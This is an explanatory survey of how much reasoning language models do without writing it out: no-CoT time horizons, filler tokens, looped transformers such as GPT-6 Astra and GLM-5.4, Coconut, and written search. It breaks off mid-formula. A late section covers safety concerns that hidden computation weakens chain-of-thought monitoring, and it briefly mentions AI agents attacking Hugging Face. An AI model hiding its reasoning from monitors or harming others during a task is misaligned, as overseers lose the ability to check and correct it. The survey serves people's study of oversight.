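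Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had earlier estimated Claude Opus 4.5's no-CoT horizon at 3.5 minutes on mathematics. Ward and colleagues, who used a much broader mix of questions, found a horizon of about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of roughly 373 days since 2019. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured growth about twice as fast on software tasks where models can write out their reasoning. If the trend continued, the no-CoT horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

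These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, and the one for the doubling time from 167 to 691 days. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. If only the benchmarks with measured times are included, the doubling time is 349 days, with an interval of 166 days to more than five years.

As a check, the researchers also measured difficulty by having o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, try each question eight times with written reasoning and counting the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this horizon doubled every 437 days. By both measures, hidden computation is growing at roughly similar speeds.

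Neither measure counts the steps the model takes. A question may take a person three minutes because it needs a long calculation, or because the person has to derive something the model has memorised. Ward and colleagues accept that their benchmarks include some factual recall.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing long questions

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the model seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

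*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. On the 31 with short answers, the fitted 50% time horizon was 2.5 hours, but the curve was nearly flat. Its slope, s, was about 0.28, so making a question ten times longer only about halves the odds of a right answer. The curve predicts 80% accuracy on questions that take a person one minute. The 2.5-hour estimate is imprecise because the curve falls so slowly, especially as the suite has few long questions.

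The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The fitted horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. They adopted that interval as their estimate and guessed that the true value was between 15 and 40 minutes. They also tried other numbers of hypothetical benchmarks, with the shortest tasks set at two hours.

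| Zero-score benchmarks added | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the suite's range |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 minutes to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes to 37 minutes |

The number of zeros the researchers add barely changes the lower end but almost entirely determines the upper end. A commenter on the post objected to the zeros, since nothing in the data rules out a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. He preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall with task length as the curve assumes, and that any horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so there are surely long benchmarks on which it would get nothing.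 That is a fair reason to add some zeros, but not to assume zero at every length from two hours up, so the commenter's version seems safer.

Dropping every benchmark on which Astra's score barely varied gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because those benchmarks contain the questions Astra is best at.

Astra's whole range lies inside GPT-5.5's interval, so the horizons alone don't prove that Astra improved on GPT-5.5. Accuracy on the same 37 benchmarks is much better evidence. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with a median gain of 12 percentage points.

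### Longer chains of facts

Answering a multi-hop question in one forward pass is hard for small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on passages of only seven sentences. To answer, the model had to follow a link in the text and then retrieve a birth year. Nearly all the models scored within 5 points of random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

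Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts, then asked two-hop questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. The models got almost none of them right. A correct two-hop answer may therefore also depend on the model having used the same fact as an intermediate step in training.

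Frontier models do far better. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The models had to give the answer in the first token, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens on any of the 540 replies from each model. In one group of questions, the answer was the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a capital city's airport is named after. The questions in this group identified the capital in different ways.

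| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol | Tries per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but "the Danube" becomes the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but "Ulm" becomes Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are rough estimates from a small set of questions, and he notes that his hop labels may be off by one.

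He ran the test because he suspected contamination. Earlier models had horizons of two or three minutes, and he thought OpenAI might have trained Astra on the problems testers were using. He dropped the suspicion because he had made up many of the questions himself, so Astra can't have seen them in training. This rules out contamination for chains of facts, but not for published mathematics problems.

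Astra could also have skipped steps, as a model does if it goes straight from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. The table is evidence against this for the longest questions. Replacing a city's name with a clue that Einstein was born there cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, though it surely knows where he was born. If it were skipping the early steps, adding one should have had little effect. More likely, it was reaching the limit of how many steps it could work out before writing. Adding a step made no difference, however, on a question about the grain used to brew a national drink. Astra's accuracy was 100% whether the question named the drink or described the country's flag. It may have gone straight from the flag to the grain, so the number of hops in a question may overstate the number of steps a model takes.

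Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which would give it several chances to look up a fact. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) found that the longest chain a small looped transformer could solve grew with each loop, reaching 25 hops at the tenth. That model was trained on such chains, so the result shows what looping makes possible but doesn't explain Astra's performance.

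### Where Astra improved and where it hardly did

Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 vary a great deal from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark, answered with no chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
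| Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| Puzzle Baron (logic puzzles) | 3% | 35% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The top and bottom rows suggest that Astra has become good at long chains but not at search. Following a chain of lookups involves no choices, whereas a hard Sudoku may require a depth-first search. To run one in its hidden layers, a model has to keep track of its assumptions and undo them when they lead to a contradiction. Sudoku also has no equivalent of a chess opening, where experience with similar positions can replace calculation.

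The middle rows don't fit this neatly. Looking ahead helps with chess puzzles and the Tower of London, and Astra improved on both by more than 30 points. Solving a grid puzzle requires finding a hidden rule, and programs that do this usually generate candidate rules and test them. Astra may do some of that internally, or it may have learned to recognise many more kinds of rule, and either would be consistent with its scores.

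Measured in human time, the median estimate of Astra's horizon is 24 minutes on competition mathematics, 1.5 minutes on Sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, using a separate curve for each benchmark. It is 1.2 minutes on chess puzzles, despite the 78% score, because most of those puzzles are quick for people. So the chess result may show little more than an ability to spot short combinations. Subramani's questions are also a weak test, since he thinks a person who knew the facts could answer them in under two minutes.

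Better heuristics could explain much of this pattern. Competition problems come in recurring types, and a model that recognises the type can go straight to a method that a person needs twenty minutes to find. Some of the published problems may also have been in Astra's training data. KenKen grids are easy to generate in huge numbers, so remembering old ones helps little, and the useful patterns in them may be too weak to replace working through the grid.

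But the grid puzzles at the bottom of the table are harder in other ways too. Even a Sudoku that needs no guessing takes dozens of deductions, and KenKen adds arithmetic to each one. A better test would use pairs of Sudokus with the same number of empty squares, one solvable by forced deductions alone and the other requiring the solver to try a number and take it back. If Astra did equally badly on both, the number of deductions would be the problem. If it did well only on the forced ones, that would be good evidence that it can follow long chains but can't backtrack.

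### Meaningless tokens that help

A model that can't write its reasoning can still benefit from extra text. Filler tokens are tokens with no information about the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. For a long time they seemed to help little, as reported in the LessWrong post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*. Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent models do gain from them, and also from seeing the question repeated. Repetition may also help in a different way, because the model has already seen the whole question when it processes the second copy.

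Astra's gain on competition mathematics grew with the amount of filler, up to a point. Ten counting tokens added 2 percentage points to a baseline of 77%, 50 added 6.5, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added 12.4, while 1,000 added slightly less than 500. With 500 tokens, Astra made less than half as many errors. This is some evidence against contamination, because meaningless numbers should help little if a model has simply memorised the answers. The gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was under 4 points.

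Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at but hardly any more sequential steps, because they add no layers. In principle, they should therefore help with work a model can do in parallel, such as looking up two separate facts, and help much less with a long chain of steps that each depend on the last.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Early filler positions contained the first number, later ones contained the second, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

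On small systems of equations, filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its working instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to give a single forward pass more positions to work in, rather than acting as a hidden chain of thought.

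Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They took pairs of questions that asked for different facts plus the same number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and patched the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer 13% of the time, so the filler positions influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

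Gains from filler vary between models and tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested counting tokens as filler on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplying four-digit numbers. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 showed no clear improvement. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting tokens but improved on some tasks with other filler, such as a list of animal names.

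In one multiplication test, filler still improved Qwen's performance when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. Those positions couldn't have been processing the question, so some of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a change in where the model directs its attention. A gain from filler is therefore not a reliable direct measure of hidden reasoning.

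Baherwani and colleagues also suggest that models could use filler for search. They trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and let it choose its own filler. Training made it more likely that at least one of eight attempts would be correct, but barely improved accuracy on a single attempt. They speculate that the filler holds several candidate answers at once. They acknowledge that more varied guessing would be enough to explain the result, and that they have no direct evidence of multiple candidates in the hidden states. To test for them, they propose sampling many answers from one set of stored filler states and checking whether several candidates appear.

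The values that Brauer and colleagues decoded don't support the idea either, because they were steps towards one answer, such as the two atomic numbers and their sum. But the experiments looked only for such values, on tasks with a single route to the answer, so a model would have had no alternatives to compare. Repeating them on puzzles like making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 would show whether targets that the model rejects can also be decoded from the dots.

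## Moving reasoning steps into hidden computation

Besides adding filler tokens, researchers have tried two ways to move more of a model's reasoning into hidden computation. The first removes the written reasoning during training, or replaces it with vectors that can't be read as text. The second runs the same layers more than once before producing each token.

### Training a model to stop writing

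In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model trained to write out its reasoning. They delete the first few tokens of the reasoning from every training example and continue training, then delete a few more, until only the question and the answer remain. At each stage the model has to move only a little more of the reasoning into its hidden layers.

With this method, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got no further than four digits. Bai and colleagues used the same method to train the two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers.

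The gains were smaller on school math word problems. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, got about 51% of them right without writing out any steps, compared with 68% when it did. This may be because multiplication always takes the same steps, so a network can learn one fixed layout for them, while each word problem needs a different chain of steps. The whole chain still has to fit into one forward pass, so the number of layers limits how long it can be.

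### Coconut and the claim of breadth-first search

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without choosing a token at each step. The model uses its last hidden state as the next input, in place of a token's vector. After a fixed number of these passes, it goes back to generating words.

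A choice among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens carries at most 16 bits of information, while its hidden state is a vector of 768 numbers. Producing each vector takes a full forward pass. A 12-layer model that produces six vectors and then answers runs 84 layers in sequence without any readable output in between. This count, called opaque serial depth, grows with every vector. Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages borrowed from Deng's method, replacing the first written step with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on.

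GPT-2 was tested on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with invented categories. Each puzzle lists rules such as "every lempus is a yumpus" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Some chains of rules don't lead to the answer, so the model has to find one that does.

| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
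| Written steps removed gradually | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

To see what the vectors contained, the researchers stopped the model after one or more of them, made it write out the remaining steps, and measured how likely it was to name each category next. The probability was spread over several categories after the first vector and narrowed with further vectors. Hao and colleagues described this as breadth-first search, in which a program follows every branch one step before following any branch two steps.

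"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" reports results that give a reason to doubt that its hidden vectors carry out a search. A model trained with its written steps gradually removed, and without any vectors, did slightly better on ProsQA, so one pass through 12 layers is enough to solve these puzzles. Any language model that is unsure what comes next also spreads its probability over several options, so that spread alone doesn't show that the model is searching.

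Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with Coconut's, later proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer using vectors can determine whether one point in a graph leads to another. It needs as many vectors as the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between any two points. Each vector holds every point reached so far, and the researchers found a similar pattern in trained models. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested Coconut on general knowledge questions. Interfering with its vectors barely changed the answers, while interfering with a written chain of thought did change them. The model also relied heavily on accidental patterns in the datasets. Vectors can therefore carry out a breadth-first search on graph puzzles, but such a search has been hard to find on ordinary questions.

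### Running the same layers again

The second route changes the network and leaves the text alone. Suppose f is a stack of layers. An ordinary transformer applies f once. A looped transformer applies it R times with the same weights:

h_r = f(h_(r−1)), for r = 1, 2, … R

The model turns the hidden state into a token only after the last loop. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about the design of language models, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeats a single layer. In one version, a small learned function gives each position a probability of stopping after each loop. The position stops when the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold, so an easy token may get one loop and a hard one four.

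Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a larger model of this kind, with 3.5 billion weights, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two layers at the start, four that it repeats, and two at the end. Every loop receives the output e of the first two layers as well as the previous hidden state, which a learned step combines:

h_r = f(combine(e, h_(r−1)))

The model receives a fresh copy of the input on each loop. The number of loops varied at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. The model can also stop early when two loops in a row give nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

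| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' model (2025) | 8, of which 4 repeat | 8 | 36 |
| The same | 8, of which 4 repeat | 64 | 260 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (ByteDance) | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Ouro has a learned gate that selects which loop's output to use. But the published code runs all four loops before the gate is applied, as Raschka points out, so the gate saves no computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B always loops twice. Its developers found that a third loop helped a little but slowed training and made it less stable. They also got better results by training the looped design from scratch than by converting an ordinary model.

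### What looping costs

Nanbeige illustrates how many weights looping saves. It has about 3 billion weights, around a quarter of which convert tokens to vectors and back. That leaves about 2.25 billion for the 22 layers, or 0.1 billion per layer.

| | 22 layers, once | 22 layers, twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers run per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Weights | 3 billion | 3 billion | 5.25 billion |
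| Layers of cache per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Looping layers saves only the storage for weights. The cache stores attention data from earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute it. A layer receives different hidden states on its second run, so it needs a second set of cache entries. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the two loops, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

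Looping also takes time because each loop has to wait for the previous one. In *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this delay by processing different loops of different tokens at once. Later loops reuse the first loop's cache for the whole text and add separate attention to the most recent tokens. They report that their model matches the accuracy of an ordinary looped model, with nearly the speed and memory use of a standard transformer.

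Estimates of how much computation looping saves differ widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, a report for Fortune, refers to studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a stricter comparison from September 2026, in which researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice. They narrowed the hidden states and added weights elsewhere so that the computation per token, the number of weights and the cache were all about the same as in a standard model. The looped models needed 6.8–18% less training compute to predict text equally well. This second estimate is the better guide to the effect of looping itself because it excludes the effect of differences in size.

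### More reasoning, but hardly more knowledge

If looping adds computation without adding weights, it should improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), as Raschka describes it, found that adding weights increased how much information a model could memorise, while looping with a fixed number of weights barely changed it. Looping did improve results on multi-step mathematics without added weights. Similarly, Geiping and colleagues' model stopped improving after about eight loops on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, but continued to improve on mathematics and programming.

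Looping can still help with questions about facts. Biran and colleagues corrected some wrong answers to two-hop questions by copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an early one. A second loop likewise feeds late hidden states back into early layers, and does so on every question. It can't supply a fact that the weights don't hold, but it gives the model another chance to use one fact to look up the next.

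### Sudoku and "latent overthinking"

Running more loops can also reduce accuracy. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) studied tiny looped models on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus where an answer counts as right only if all 81 cells are correct. Their baseline, an existing design called TRM, passes the whole output of each loop to the next. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872.

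To find out why, the researchers decoded the board as the loops ran. In the second half of the run, TRM changed its entries in initially empty cells 77 times per puzzle on average, and ended with slightly more errors than it had at the halfway point. About a fifth of its correct entries turned wrong at least once. Of the boards that TRM had completely solved, 19.7% contained errors again 36 updates later, where an update is a group of loops that runs 26 layers. The researchers call this latent overthinking.

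Their remedy, InfiLoop, lets the model decide how much of each loop's output to accept. If z_t is the new output and h_(t−1) is the running state, then

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t × (z_t − h_(t−1))

where γ_t lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives the old rule, in which the new output replaces everything. A value of 0.4 keeps 60% of the old state. The value of γ_t depends on a learned score for the new output, compared with the scores of earlier outputs, whose weight fades with every loop. The model needs to store only one running total and one number per token, however long it runs.

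InfiLoop solved 90.9% of the Sudoku puzzles after 1,872 layers, and all of those stayed solved over the next 36 updates. With the full procedure, a model of only 7 million weights solved 97.9% of the test set. Three language models from 2025, including DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion weights, solved none. The gap reflects specialised training more than size, because the small models had trained on a million variations of 1,000 Sudokus.

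Two of the paper's claims need qualifying. The researchers say that InfiLoop still improves beyond 20,000 layers, but its accuracy rose only from 92.4% at 3,744 layers to 92.74% at 24,960. And TRM doesn't always get worse with depth. A retrained version scored 73.6% on the standard test and 83.65% on a sample of puzzles when it ran for 24,960 layers. Overthinking therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained.

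The score matters more than the accuracy for the question of search. In puzzles that took a while to solve, γ stayed near 0.40 while the board was wrong, jumped to 0.91 on the update that completed the solution, and then returned to 0.56, its value when all outputs score the same. In puzzles that the model never solved, γ stayed low. The scorer was given no information about which boards were correct, yet the median score was 7.25 for fully correct boards, 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells, and −0.58 for boards with 33.

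The model proposes a board, scores it, and uses the score to decide whether to adopt it. Like the revised routes in the Sokoban network, this comes close to the working definition of search. But the scorer is a single learned direction applied to each cell's state separately, so it can't check the rows and columns itself. The scorer may be detecting a sign that the rest of the network has settled. Removing the score lowered performance by only 6–7 percentage points, so most of the solving happens without it. The experiments also don't show the model trying a number, reaching a contradiction and returning to the point where it tried that number. A model that repeatedly corrects its whole board could produce the same curves.

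### Reading the loops

If developers train a looped model to stop after any number of loops, its final layers can turn the state after each loop into words, which makes it convenient to inspect the model's hidden computation. A model that always runs two loops, like Nanbeige, has had no such training, so there is less reason to expect the state after its first loop to be readable.

The results so far suggest that models do several kinds of hidden computation, and that search is not the most common. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded the hidden states of Geiping and colleagues' model, which loops through some of its layers, as it solved small arithmetic problems. If the loops replaced written steps, the intermediate result should appear before the final answer. They found only limited evidence of this, and the decoded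 results varied from one layer of the loop to the next. Extra loops also helped far less than writing out the steps.

In an informal test of Ouro-2.6B, the output token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. Many of the remaining changes affected phrasing, not ideas. Here most loops refine a choice the model has already made, and only a small share of tokens seem to need the extra depth. But a changed token doesn't show whether the later loops recalled a fact, did a calculation or rejected an alternative.

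A clearer case comes from a small looped transformer in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026). Its hidden state cycled through four positions, and states four loops apart were almost the same, with an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers conclude that, on some kinds of problem, looped transformers can learn a step-by-step procedure that works for longer inputs than they trained on. The four-position cycle is an automaton like the one that tracks the cups in a shell game, which takes many steps without choosing between alternatives.

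The evidence for extra recall is strongest in small models trained to chain facts, where each loop let the network follow a longer chain. In Ouro, testers mostly see refinement. The Sudoku models come closest to search, and their task also rewards it most directly.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also called looping. OpenAI has not published the design. Kahn writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Raschka calls looping in Astra a rumour without official confirmation, though he thinks it highly likely.

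Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" is narrower than either account. It limits the total depth but not the number of loops, so if one pass through Astra were half as deep as GPT-4, four passes would fit under the limit. Raschka notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit. He attributes most of Astra's strength to better training methods and data.

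An outside tester replied with an experiment that gave models long lists of small calculations on a few variables, such as b = b − d and then d = a + 1, and asked for the final value of one variable. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. At a 50% success rate, Astra handled lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and seven times as long as GPT-4 did. The tester then found that Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long list from statistical patterns. To prevent this, the tester built one version with only swaps and another with only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still led by about a factor of three.

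This is good evidence that depth alone doesn't explain what Astra can do without writing out its steps, which fits its lead on the immediate-answer benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that Pachocki's figure leaves something out. Ordinary models seem to use their later layers poorly, so a model could improve a great deal at the same depth by using them better. The new versions also don't remove every shortcut, since a network can combine swaps in pairs, as with the shuffled cups.

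The tester also raised the possibility that Astra might let the early loops of one token read cached results from the late loops of earlier tokens, as some designs do, including a memory-saving mode of Geiping and colleagues' model. The longest chain of hidden steps can then grow with the length of the text, even if every token gets the same few loops. OpenAI hasn't said whether its factor of two applies to one token or to a whole answer. But there is no evidence that Astra works this way, and a commenter pointed out that it would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's staff have said.

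### GLM-5.4

More detail is public about GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced on 23 November 2026. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, it is the company's first flagship model with a looped design. It runs 28 of the layers from its predecessor, GLM-5, twice. Z.ai says this lets a model with about 750 billion weights match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

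According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same family, has 78 layers. If GLM-5.4 also has 78, a token passes through 106 layers instead of 78, a 36% increase. That is modest compared with the 260 layers that Geiping and colleagues' much smaller model can run.

Z.ai's explanation matches the research on small models. The Korean OhmyNews article *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"* quotes the company as saying that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more effective computation. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, looping added about 10% to the training compute and raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 19.17 to 30.42. The cache uses a compromise like the Parallel Loop Transformer's, in which both loops share one cache for distant text and store separate entries only for the most recent part.

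Z.ai also reports that GLM-5.4 writes 10–15% fewer tokens. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company's interpretation is that some of the reasoning has moved from the written text into the loops. That is possible, but more capable models also generally write less because they make fewer false starts. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to decode the loops and find the steps that are missing from the text.

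Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by further training the existing base model. Nanbeige's developers had found this method weaker than training a looped model from scratch, so a model of this size that was looped from the start might gain more. Z.ai admits that GLM-5.4 sometimes reasons for too long, going over a problem again and revising its conclusions. The company is studying ways to give harder tasks more loops, and it plans a much larger model with more weights and greater depth. The GLM-5.4 results all come from Z.ai's own tests. In November, Z.ai was still withholding the weights until it finished its safety work. Customers have been able to use the model through its API since 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*.

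### Why safety researchers object

Developers read a model's chain of thought to check whether the model is doing something it shouldn't. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network in Washington, told Kahn that investigators relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report on Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

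Most of the concern is about how much further developers might take looping. Astra still writes out its reasoning, although Kahn's article describes the final answer as a looped model's only readable output. A 32-layer stack that runs twice also has about the same hidden depth as an ordinary 64-layer model. But adding layers makes all of training more expensive, while a developer can raise the number of loops late in training or even afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical limits.

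It is unclear whether looping has already made models harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's safety report, Astra's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and less informative. Raschka argues that no evidence links this to loops. Pachocki calls monitoring "fragile" and agrees that it is getting harder, but says the reasons don't depend on changes in architecture.

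## Search written out in the reasoning text

A model that reasons in text can search much further than one that must keep everything in its hidden layers, because the text stores each intermediate result. The model can return to an option it wrote down hundreds of tokens ago. The search as a whole is limited by the length of the text, since the number of layers limits only each step.

Countdown, a number puzzle that takes its name from a television game show, makes this easy to see. The player combines some given numbers to reach a target, such as 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A written search might go like this:

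| Reasoning text | Numbers left | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 44 − 36 = 8 | 74, 24, 8 | Proposes a first step |
| 24 − 8 = 16 | 74, 16 | Proposes a second step |
| 74 − 16 = 58 and 74 + 16 = 90, both too big | none | Rejects the second step |
| Back to 74, 24, 8. 74 − 24 = 50 | 50, 8 | Tries another second step |
| 50 − 8 = 42, too big | none | Rejects the first step as well |
| Back to the start. 74 − 44 = 30 | 24, 36, 30 | Tries another first step |
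| 36 − 24 = 12 | 30, 12 | Proposes a second step |
| 30 − 12 = 18 | 18 | Reaches the target |

With four numbers, there are 24 possible first steps (6 pairs × 4 operations), 12 second steps and 4 last steps, which makes 1,152 sequences. This search needed nine calculations because the model used heuristics to choose what to try. One heuristic favours subtraction when the target is small, and another rules out 74 × 16. The first suggestion was wrong, but it added only a few lines because the model could go back. A model that answers at once from a bag of heuristics can't go back, so a wrong suggestion directly affects its answer.

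### Training on failed attempts

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more when its training text includes failed attempts as well as finished solutions. They ran 12 search programs, variants of breadth-first and depth-first search with simple heuristics, on 500,000 Countdown problems and recorded every step as text. About 57% of these searches reached the target. They trained a model with 250 million weights from scratch on this text, and an identical model on a short correct solution to each problem.

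The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.73% for the other model. It had seen fewer correct solutions, but it could recover from a bad first step. An output also counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in the text, so one search could contain dozens of tries. The gain therefore comes at least partly from more tries, and may not reflect better judgement about each step.

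One of their recorded searches uses the same four numbers as above. The program keeps five first steps and visits them in order of how close the sum of the remaining numbers is to the target, 18. It starts with 74 − 44 = 30, and its next calculation leaves 30 and 12. But it searches breadth-first, so it works through the other four first steps before it calculates 30 − 12 = 18.

With five numbers, such searches can run to 60,000 tokens, but this model could read only 4,096. The programs therefore used heuristics to discard branches. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that this made the searches shorter but less successful.

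Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own successes. It then solved about 36% of a set of problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 programs could solve. Its searches didn't closely match those of any single program. Today's reasoning models mostly learn to search through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers instead.

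### Do models use what they write?

A model could choose its answer by heuristics and still write out a search that has no effect on the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 whose full reasoning was available.

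GPT-5 converted each text into a tree of every move the model had considered. If the model considered two moves and imagined two replies to the first, the tree has two branches, and the first splits in two. A person also converted 140 texts, and GPT-5's trees matched these exactly in 75% of cases. Most of the others differed by about one move.

The models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for human players, but those depths were inferred from the players' choices because people don't write out their search. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, without changing its weights, it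 searched more and won more.

To find out which parts of the tree affect the move, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (best value among the positions that follow)

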